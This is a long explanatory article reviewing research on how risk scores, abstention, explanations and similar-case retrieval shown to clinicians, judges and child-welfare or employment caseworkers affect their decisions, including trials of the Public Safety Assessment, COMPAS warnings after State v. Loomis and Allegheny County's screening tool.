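Developers often estimate the benefit of abstention by combining the model's past predictions with decisions that people made without AI. This assumes that a doctor who knows the model has abstained will decide as she would have without a model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. As in their earlier survey with biased models, participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination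 of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, or none of them. The AI gave a separate prediction for each condition.

Everyone treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed all its predictions. For the other 134, it replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the AI had a prediction to withhold:

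| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, where the patient needed one | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, where the patient needed none | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

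This test favoured abstention in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system therefore hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were right. Software in real use has no confirmed diagnosis to check its predictions against. In the invented hospital, more than half of the hidden predictions were right, and another 130 wrong ones were still shown.

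The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. But the clinicians who saw wrong predictions had the cases in the same order and gave many more unnecessary treatments, so order can't explain the whole pattern. The participants also made their treatment decisions in an online survey, for a $50 gift card.

### What silence tells the user

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Everyone in the abstention group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a warning at the start was apparently not enough to prevent this. Another possibility is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions, so that a clinician who saw the AI flag heart failure and abstain on pneumonia would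 think of heart failure first.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what an abstention means. However, the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance, and the experienced group included more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

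In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi and colleagues varied whether people working with conservation data learned that the AI had deferred, and whether they saw its prediction. The choice of message significantly affected people's accuracy.

On the invented ward, it would be a serious mistake for a doctor to take a blank space as reassurance. Of the 240 patients whose predictions the 80% threshold hides, 130 (54%) deteriorated, compared with 20% of all patients. A blank should therefore worry the doctor more than an average prediction would. In another system, a blank might mean that a blood test was missing or that the patient was unlike anyone in the training data, and the doctor could then infer little about the risk from it.

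The display could remove the ambiguity by explaining why the model abstained. It could also report that 54% of such patients deteriorated, but the model would then be replacing the 72% prediction with a less specific one instead of abstaining.

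## What judges are shown

Judges usually get much simpler aids than prediction sets. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a few scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. The display rarely includes a range for the scores.

Hundreds of localities in at least 26 US states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*. The PSA scores the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date, the risk of a new arrest and the risk of an arrest for violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the initiative that promotes the tool, lists nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Each factor adds points to one or more of the scores. For an invented defendant, the failure-to-appear score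 works like this:

| Factor | Defendant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One | 2 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

A conversion table turns these 4 points into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Without the missed court date, the defendant would have 2 points and a score of 3. Because the tool only adds up points, the points explain the score exactly, without the problems of dividing a complicated model's prediction between features.

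In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report that judges in Utah receive the scores, the defendant's value for each factor, the events in the record behind those values, and a recommendation. The violence score appears only as a flag, present or absent. The recommendation comes from a local table that matches scores to release conditions, so judges in different counties can receive different recommendations for the same scores.

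APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says reports must show the three scores separately and may not combine them, but the local table can still combine them. The table in City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* converts the two numerical scores into a single "Risk Level" and raises it by one if the violence flag is present. All the combinations it lists with a failure-to-appear score of 6 are Risk Level 5. From the level alone, a judge couldn't tell whether the defendant is likely to commit another offence or just to miss a hearing, for which a text reminder might be enough.

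COMPAS, a commercial tool that some courts use at sentencing, ranks defendants from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. A score of 10 places a defendant in the riskiest tenth of that group, and scores from 8 to 10 count as "high". Its maker keeps the formula secret.

### Why "high risk" can mean 40%

A rank doesn't show how likely a person is to reoffend. If 10% of a comparison group reoffended, the riskiest tenth would score 10 even if three-quarters of them never reoffended.

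PSA scores aren't probabilities either. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. About 40% of defendants with the highest score for new criminal activity had a new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with 8% of those with the lowest score. So the score separated the groups well, yet most of the "highest-risk" defendants had no new arrest. (The rate among released defendants may be somewhat higher. The report's figures suggest that about 17% of the sample stayed in jail, where a new arrest is unlikely.)

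The label is even further from the probability when the outcome is rare. In the same sample, 13% of defendants had the violence flag and 6% had a violent arrest or charge. Among 1,000 released defendants with those proportions, 130 would have the flag and 60 would later have a violent arrest or charge. If half of those 60 had been flagged, they would make up only 30 of the 130 flagged defendants (23%). Even if all 60 had been flagged, the figure would be 46%.

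Like the invented patient's 72%, the 40% describes a group, while the defendant in front of the judge will either have a new arrest or not. If the judge knows nothing else that matters, 40% is the best available estimate for this defendant. If she knows something relevant that the tool doesn't, such as that the defendant has just finished drug treatment, she has a reason to depart from it. Missed court dates are not a reason to raise the estimate, because the score already includes them, but a report that lists the factors beside the scores makes it easy to count them twice.

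Showing judges a range would be simple. In New Mexico, 48.5% of defendants with the highest failure-to-appear score came to court as required, with a 95% interval of 44.8% to 52.1%. Severson and colleagues recommend telling decision-makers more about uncertainty, particularly for violent crime.

However, that interval only reflects how precisely the study measured the rate in New Mexico, and the score may work much worse elsewhere. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Zottola and colleagues found that failure-to-appear scores did a poor job of separating people who missed court from people who didn't. The scores also predicted less well for Native Americans than for white people, and for women than for men. They advise the county not to use the scores to set release conditions. Their sample included only people released without cash bail, so the scores might predict better across all defendants.

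### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a kind of uncertainty cue. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included three COMPAS bar charts, all showing a high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores because the formula was secret, and that using them violated his right to due process.

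The court ruled against him unanimously, as the tool's maker reports in equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*. Judges may consider COMPAS scores, but the scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions:

- The maker has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
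- The scores are based on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers designed it to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges decide on sentences.

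According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the ruling cited ProPublica's own investigation of the tool.

Like an overall accuracy figure, the cautions are the same for every case, so they can't show a judge which scores to doubt. They also contain no numbers. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders doesn't learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the offender being sentenced. The caution about groups is the least useful, because it applies to every statistical prediction, good or bad.

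Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* summarises an experiment in which Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants decided whether to grant bail in past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also didn't make them any better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Plainer wording made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants that the tool's accuracy was low.

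Participants followed the advice significantly less often only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for right answers. Even then, they rejected more of the advice that was closer to the truth, so the warnings increased under-reliance. The participants were lay people deciding on bail, whereas the court was concerned with judges passing sentence. Judges have more experience to weigh against a score, but they see the same cautions in file after file and may stop reading them.

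### Lay people and different explanations

Many experiments on predicting reoffending use members of the public because judges are hard to recruit. Wang and Yin compared four aids on this task in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021). One showed how much each feature mattered to the model in general, and another showed this for the individual prediction. The other two were similar cases and counterfactuals. Wang and Yin assessed whether each aid helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it in the right cases.

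Feature scores for the individual prediction met more of these goals than the other aids. Counterfactuals did not help people trust the model in the right cases, although they are often said to resemble how people explain decisions to one another. On a second task, identifying the type of forest on a piece of land, many of the aids met none of the goals. Wang and Yin attribute the difference to participants' knowledge. Most people have some idea of how earlier convictions relate to reoffending and can compare a feature score with it, but few know which trees grow at what altitude.

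*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports that no type of explanation changed how accurately people predicted reoffending with AI help. Interactive explanations also did not significantly reduce people's agreement with the AI's wrong predictions. But participants were more likely to call the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive.

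### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

Judges reacted to counterfactuals differently from what one would expect based on the lay experiments. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting judges from districts that used the PSA to think aloud while deciding invented cases. The judges first made a decision with the usual PSA report, then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation more or less restrictive.

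At first, the judges generally thought that the defendant's record had really changed. One wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Several were confused to see changes in both directions at once. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges stopped considering them, and none of these counterfactuals altered a decision. Better training for the second group of four judges didn't help.

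Yacoby and colleagues attribute judges' initial misunderstanding of the explanations to legal training rather than a lack of statistical knowledge. Judges are used to asking whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not how a formula would have rated a defendant with a different past. The misunderstanding could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction that existed only in the explanation.

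Only one of the eight judges suggested using the counterfactuals as the researchers had hoped. If a single change moved the recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring, this judge would start to wonder about the tool's calculations.

Several judges paid more attention to the charge and the listed factors than to the scores. Another judge mistakenly thought the score for new criminal activity described the present charge, and objected that a defendant with one charge should not have a 2. The extra point or points probably reflected the defendant's youth. Eight judges are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and what they said about their habits may not match what they do in court.

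### Judges with and without the PSA

Two randomised trials show what happens in court. In one, court commissioners in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the PSA report for a random half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the report moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the report and 58% when they didn't. The report may matter most when the decision is close. At one hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the commissioner called the decision "a close call", released the defendant without cash bail and said he was going along with the PSA.

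These shifts had no measurable effect on what defendants did next. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA did not separate Dane County's defendants well by risk and that bail did little to deter them. They estimate that the bail decision would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. For the other 95%, even a perfect prediction couldn't have helped a commissioner prevent an offence by choosing a different kind of bail.

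Wrong decisions are harder to count in court than on a ward, because if a commissioner demands cash bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have offended without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get around this problem by using the random assignment of reports to cases. Suppose that commissioners without the report release 75 out of 100 defendants without cash bail, of whom 60 stay out of trouble and 15 offend. With the report, 62 of those released stay out of trouble and 14 offend. Because the reports were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Releasing two more of them therefore means demanding bail needlessly from two fewer. Adding the one fewer released offender gives three fewer mistakes per 100 cases.

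In interim data on 1,891 cases, the real commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time without the report and 75% with it, but the rate of wrong decisions stayed the same. If the commissioners had followed every recommendation, they would have made more mistakes, as measured by missed court dates or violent offences. The PSA tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

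In Utah, by contrast, the judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. They made the first decision from the file, without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, Imai and colleagues' figures imply that judges granted it 20% of the time without the report and 28% with it. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad one thinks it is to demand bail unnecessarily. The worse one thinks it is, the more their analysis favours decisions made with the report.

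A judge can therefore respond to a risk report without getting better at judging risk. Neither trial tested the scores and the list of factors separately, so it is unclear which part of the report the judges responded to. Other evidence on the PSA is often harder to interpret. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, but the county had introduced the PSA together with other reforms.

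### Similar cases by legal factors

Judges also look for similar past cases, as they did long before computers. Legal retrieval software, like medical software, needs a rule for what makes two cases alike. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s for trade secret disputes. It compares cases by facts that help one side or the other. Developers of later programs called these facts "factors".

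Suppose a bakery sues a former employee for taking a secret recipe. The employee had signed a confidentiality agreement and copied documents, both of which help the bakery. But the bakery had shown the recipe to its suppliers, which helps the employee. The software finds three past cases:

| Past case | Factors shared with the present case | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agreement, copied documents | Company |
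| B | Agreement, disclosure to suppliers | Employee |
| C | Agreement | Company |

Case A is closer to the present case than C, because it shares every factor that C shares and more. Neither A nor B is closer, since each shares a factor that the other lacks. Nearest-neighbour retrieval would rank them by weighting each factor. HYPO instead keeps both cases and uses them to build arguments. The bakery cites A. The employee replies that the company in A had kept its secret from outsiders, and cites B. The bakery answers that the employee in B had copied nothing.

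This is a much better aid for a judge than a similarity score of 0.93, because she can see why each case is relevant and how the other side would answer it. But someone has to read every past case and record its factors. Language models can now do much of this reading and recording, but if a model misses the disclosure to suppliers, the judge may never see case B.

Most large databases search by text instead, using learned similarity or shared words. This works for any area of law without expert labelling. But two judgments about stolen recipes may use almost the same words even though one employee signed an agreement and the other refused to. A dispute over a customer list might raise the same legal question as the bakery's case but rank far down the results.

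### Similar-case search in Chinese courts

Guiding opinions from China's Supreme People's Court, which took effect on a trial basis in July 2020, require judges to search for similar cases when, for example, a case is going to their court's adjudication committee or the rules for deciding it are unclear or inconsistent. The opinions define a similar case as one with a final judgment that resembles the present case in its basic facts, points in dispute and legal questions. Judges then report the search results to their colleagues or write a separate search report for the file.

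The opinions also set an order for the search. The judge starts with the Supreme People's Court's guiding cases, then moves to its other cases, those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next court up and her own court. She can stop once she finds a similar case at one level. Except for guiding cases, she should look first at cases from the past three years. Search methods include keywords, links to statutes and links between cases, so the software proposes candidates and the judge decides which meet the definition.

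A judge should follow the approach of a guiding case unless it conflicts with newer law or a newer guiding case has replaced it. Other similar cases are only for reference. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must state in the judgment whether the court followed it and why.

Since 2024, courts have also had the People's Court Case Database, a collection of cases reviewed by the Supreme People's Court. Rules issued that year require judges at every level to search the database when they hear a case and to take similar cases in it into account. Judges may use a case's reasoning in their own, but may not cite the case as the legal basis for the judgment. Reviewing the cases in advance avoids some of the problems of text search, because there are fewer poor decisions for the software to find. But it gives the people who choose the cases a great deal of influence over what judges see.

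Some Chinese courts have tried software that warns a judge when a draft judgment departs from the outcomes of similar cases. The warning can catch careless sentencing, but it can also discourage a judge from departing from the usual outcome when the software has missed something unusual about the case.

### Why a precedent is different from a similar patient

Suppose the software finds ten cases like the bakery's, and the company won seven. If these were patients and seven had deteriorated, that would suggest a risk of around 70%, with a wide margin of error. But in a legal system with binding precedent, a single ruling by a higher court can outweigh all ten cases. A lower-court judge has to follow that ruling even if she thinks it is wrong, unless she can show that her case differs in a legally relevant way.

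The earlier ruling is therefore a reason to decide the same way, because of the authority of the court that made it and the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. A similar patient who deteriorated, by contrast, gives the doctor only evidence of what may happen, and she will try to prevent it.

A risk score is evidence for a judge in the same sense that similar patients' cases are evidence for a doctor. It helps her estimate the risk, but she has to look to the law to decide how much risk justifies detention.

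The difference also affects how researchers can test a retrieval tool. The doctor will know by tomorrow whether the invented patient deteriorated, and the hospital can calculate the model's local accuracy from many such cases, but no later event shows whether a judge chose the right precedent. Researchers can measure how often software predicts what courts will decide, but a prediction that matches a court's mistake is then scored as correct, just as misdiagnoses in hospital records can inflate local accuracy.

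### Cases that do not exist

When a language model writes citations without searching a database, it generates text that resembles a citation, and the case may not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order that relied on two fictitious cases. One party's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and the judge had signed it.

Connecting the model to a database makes it less likely to invent cases, but it can still cite a real case for a rule the court never laid down. A judge has to read the judgment to discover this error, whereas she can discover an invented case by looking it up.

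## What caseworkers in public agencies are shown

Caseworkers, like judges, mostly see a score. An employment counsellor may see a newly registered jobseeker's estimated chance of staying out of work, and a child-welfare screener may see a reported child's estimated chance of ending up in foster care. In both services, researchers have also tried showing caseworkers the features behind the score.

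### Feature scores in six job centres

Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union must rate each newly registered person's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. Long-term unemployment means being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that ran there from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors saw a model's rating and risk score for each person, kept the rating or replaced it with their own, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

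In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw risk ratings without an explanation. In three others, 79 counsellors saw the ratings along with six features picked out by SHAP. High ratings came with the six features that had raised the risk most, low ratings with the six that had lowered it most, and medium ratings with three of each. A counsellor looking at a high rating therefore saw nothing that had counted against it.

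The results cover 5,728 cases in which the model gave a high rating. The analysis singled out college education because the model treated it as raising the risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Counsellors with explanations gave accurate final ratings less often than counsellors without them, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six features and by 13.9 points when it was.

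Most of the extra errors came from overrides. The published coefficients imply that when college education was on the list and counsellors replaced the high rating, they were correct about 19 percentage points less often than counsellors who overrode comparable ratings without a list. When they kept the rating, the gap was about 7 points. Wan and colleagues don't report how often each group overrode the model, so the list may have led counsellors to override many more graduates' ratings, or to override the same number but choose the wrong ones.

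The counsellors had some reason to doubt the model's ratings of college graduates. When they saw no explanations, their overrides of high ratings were correct about 27 percentage points more often in cases where the explanation would have listed college education than where it would not. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew counsellors' attention to this one disagreement and away from the rest of the person's record.

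The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers randomised six centres rather than the 156 individual counsellors, so a difference between local job markets could look like an effect of the explanations, especially as the follow-up year overlapped with the pandemic. In an earlier paper, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (2021), Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues found that the explanations slightly raised confidence and had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions. Both results can be true, since the later one covers only high ratings. But dividing the data by rating and then by feature makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

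### Did the explanations strengthen counsellors' beliefs?

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, argue that the explanations caused confirmation bias in the same experiment. On this account, counsellors became more confident when the listed features matched what they already believed. The researchers inferred those beliefs by finding the seven features that best predicted counsellors' final ratings. Their regression gives these averages:

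| Counsellors' confidence (1 to 5) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six features matched | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| Four or more matched | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Explanations were associated with more confidence when the features matched than when they didn't. But nearly all of that difference comes from the first row, where the features didn't match and explanations lowered confidence. When the features matched, explanations raised confidence by only 0.03 points. A counsellor who becomes less sure after seeing six reasons she would not have thought of may be reacting sensibly.

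The seven features may not represent the counsellors' own beliefs either, because counsellors gave their ratings after seeing the model's. Five of the seven, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy, are also among the nine features that best predicted the model's ratings. The "match" may therefore partly measure how much counsellors agreed with the model.

A better test used the features that led counsellors to depart from the model. They tended to raise the ratings of non-EU citizens, people from Portuguese-speaking African countries and people with a ninth-grade education, among others. When counsellors raised a rating and the list included at least two such features, their confidence averaged 3.79, compared with 3.61 for counsellors who had no list. Here the explanation seems to have strengthened a belief, and possibly a prejudice. But when counsellors lowered a rating,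 the corresponding figures were 3.76 and 3.78. The claim that explanations amplify beliefs therefore has support for upward overrides but very little elsewhere.

### From a phone call to a risk score

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't investigate them all. If a neighbour reports that a six-year-old is often alone at night, for example, a hotline worker writes down the allegation. In the Colorado county described in *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a supervisor can order an immediate investigation if the child seems to be in danger. Otherwise, a team of screeners discusses the report the next day, usually for five to ten minutes. They read the allegation, weigh the facts that raise or lower the risk, and decide whether to "screen in" the family for investigation.

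The model adds a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The score is easy to misread. In another trial in Colorado, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen showed these percentages in a corner, but the screeners appear to have discussed only the scores.

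The model in that trial also had no information from the neighbour's call. It relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection, so a family with no history could get a low score even if the new allegation was grave, and a family with a long history could get a high score even if the complaint didn't amount to neglect. The screeners did have information from the call, so they had good grounds to override some of the model's scores.

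### Sibyl's five screens

Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 screeners and supervisors to find out what should accompany the score. When three teams tried the score alone on past reports, they tended to ignore it if it disagreed with their own view. One team said they wished they knew "how we got to the score". The researchers then designed Sibyl, a tool with five screens, and had 13 screeners test four of them in 73 case reviews:

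| Screen | What it shows | Reviews in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | SHAP scores for this child | 91.8% |
| Factor distributions | Past children with the same score, and the share removed from home | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changes up to four features | 16.4% |
| Global importance | How much each feature matters to the model in general | 0% |
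| Similar cases | Timelines of children with similar records | Not tested |

The SHAP scores had the advantage of being on the default page, but that alone doesn't explain such a large lead. They also suited screeners' existing practice of listing risk factors and protective factors side by side. Screeners thought global importance might be useful in training but offered too much information for a live decision.

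The researchers made several changes in response to screeners' comments. The first version listed more than 400 features, many with scores of almost zero, so they cut the default list to ten. The model had one feature for a child's age and others for age groups, which could produce puzzling combinations of scores, so the new version added these scores together.

One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's score, and could not imagine how that was protective. The bar may have described the model correctly, since a missing date can lower a prediction simply because of how the agency keeps its records. But Sibyl labelled the bars "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms that social workers use for facts about a family.

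The study does not show whether Sibyl improved decisions. The researchers used allegations from real reports but generated the feature values artificially to protect privacy, so there were no real outcomes to compare decisions with. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that it agreed with their intuition, which doesn't help anyone catch a mistake that the screener and the model share.

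### Why similar cases became a tool for supervisors

Sibyl's similar-case screen used nearest-neighbour retrieval to find past cases, weighting every feature equally. It showed the current child's history alongside those of past children, with each report, investigation and removal marked on a common timeline. In early interviews, some screeners liked the idea, but others thought it would be too much to take in within a few minutes.

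When screeners saw the design, their more serious objection was that their training discourages them from basing a decision about one family on another that seems similar, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose the five most similar children all ended up in foster care. A team that investigates because of this may find grounds for removal that it would not have looked for in another home, and the child then becomes a sixth example for the next team.

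Zytek and colleagues therefore left the similar-cases screen out of the tool for active decisions. County officials suggested using it afterwards to investigate unusual predictions. A supervisor could ask, for example, why a child with an uneventful history had scored 19, and find that the nearest records belonged to a very different kind of family. Screeners also preferred to use the sandbox for supervision, because a changed score could look like advice about what to change in the family.

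### What screeners do with the score

Without feature scores, screeners invent their own explanations. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. Teams with access to the tool saw a score from 1 to 20 and the removal rate for each score. They ignored the rates and found middling scores useless. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number".

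When a score contradicted the team's view, caseworkers usually explained it away, saying that it gave too much weight to old history or was high "probably because of the alcohol". Some of these guesses were wrong. For instance, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. A list of the model's features would have corrected that mistake, but it might not have changed many decisions. Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports for which a high score changed the outcome, and no significant link between scores and decisions.

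In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills randomised households so that screeners could see scores for some children and not for others. The screeners had no explanation of why a score was high or low. In a February 2026 update, children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower when scores were available (p = 0.046).

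The evidence for that benefit is fairly good, because hospital records don't depend on the agency's opinion of a family. But the p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers specified the six components in advance but not how to combine them.

The screeners achieved this without investigating more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history already summed up in a number, they spent more of the discussion on what the number left out, such as who now lived in the home and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating by score alone would have done worse, but they inferred this from the data because they could not legally test it.

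The timing of the score may help explain why the two counties differ. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the team looked up the score after hearing the allegation and then deliberated. In Douglas County, the team was supposed to reach an assessment before looking at the score. Asking for an independent judgement first protects users from over-reliance, but a team that has already reached a judgement may just agree with the score or dismiss it. Neither study tested this explanation, and the counties differed in other ways.

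### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether call screeners resist wrong scores in real cases. The county introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a new report. Screeners see the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If a placement score is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval to screen the family out.

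For some time, the software wrongly entered zeros for certain features, such as indicators of past contact with services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated what the scores should have been in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, call workers screened in nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second.

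The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly responded to these errors only in the top range, where they screened in 57% of the families the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all families marked that way.

This doesn't show that the workers detected the fault, since they could see the correct history in the county's database and may have judged the family from that. The database also made this error relatively easy to withstand. When a model makes a wrong prediction from correct data, workers can't find the mistake by checking the records.

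The tool showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had, a worker who saw "no earlier reports" beside a family she knew well might have discovered the fault, or she might have accepted the list of reasons as a summary and never opened the database.

Experience probably helped too, since these workers had screened calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of colleagues who had once worked without scores. The data on the fault end in December 2017. As staff leave, fewer workers will have learned to judge a family without a score.

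GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers, by departing from the tool's scores, made decisions that were less racially unequal than decisions based on the scores alone would have been. One worker dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no significant change in disparities. The two findings are compatible because workers can offset a tool's disparities without reducing the ones that existed before it.

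### Outcomes that the agency decides

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the Allegheny model as predicting whether an investigation will end in foster care placement. Because a child enters foster care only if the authorities decide on it, such a model partly predicts what the agency will do. A patient's deterioration, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the hospital writes in the record.

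Suppose an agency had removed children from families on benefits twice as often as from other families with the same problems. A model trained on those decisions would learn to score families on benefits higher. SHAP would correctly list benefits as a reason for the score. Similar-case retrieval would find other families on benefits whose children the agency had removed. A 48% prediction could be perfectly calibrated, because 48 of every 100 children given that prediction would go into care. The three aids would be consistent with one another, and none would reveal the unequal treatment.

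Removal still has some value as a measure. In Grimon and Mills' control group, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kind associated with maltreatment, and this held across the main racial and income groups. An agency can run the same kind of check with any outcome that its own staff don't decide.

Evaluations of risk models can be hard to interpret. Eiermann (2024) found that using the models during investigations in 121 counties reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. Investigators decide what counts as confirmed, so the fall could mean fewer mistaken findings or more missed abuse.

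### Interventions that change the outcome

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, point out that most risk models answer the wrong question. A screener wants to know what will happen if nobody investigates. A model trained on all past families estimates what happened under the agency's usual decisions:

standard model: P(new report | family's record)

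what the screener needs: P(new report if nobody investigates | family's record)

An invented county shows how far apart these can be. Its screeners know that infants are vulnerable and investigate most reports about them, and the investigations work:

| | Infants | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new report without an investigation | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of a new report after an investigation | 10% | 10% |
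| Share of families investigated | 90% | 20% |
| **Rate of new reports in the records** | **13%** | **26%** |

For infants, the recorded rate of new reports is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. A model trained on these records would predict 13% for an infant and give infancy a negative feature score, as if it lowered the risk. A screener who looked at 100 similar infants would find only 13 with a new report, and the 13% prediction would also pass a calibration check. If she were reassured by this and screened the infant out, the risk would be 40%.

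When the model predicts removal, the distortion can be in the opposite direction. The agency usually finds grounds for removal by investigating, so features that prompt screeners to investigate will tend to raise the prediction.

One remedy is to train the model only on families that the agency did not investigate. In the invented county, this would give the correct 40% and 30% if screeners chose at random within each age group. But real screeners investigate the families that sound worst, so the infants left in the training data would be those with milder allegations, and the model would underestimate the risk for the other infants. Coston and colleagues' approach assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They think this may be reasonable in child welfare if the data include details of the call. The assumption would be much harder to defend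 for the Colorado models, which leave out the current allegation.

They also propose a fairer way to test a model. It combines an estimate of what would have happened without an investigation with an estimate of how likely the agency was to investigate each family. If the assumption holds, the result is reliable as long as either estimate is right. An ordinary calibration check would make the correct figure of 40% look too high, because only 13% of infants in the records had a new report.

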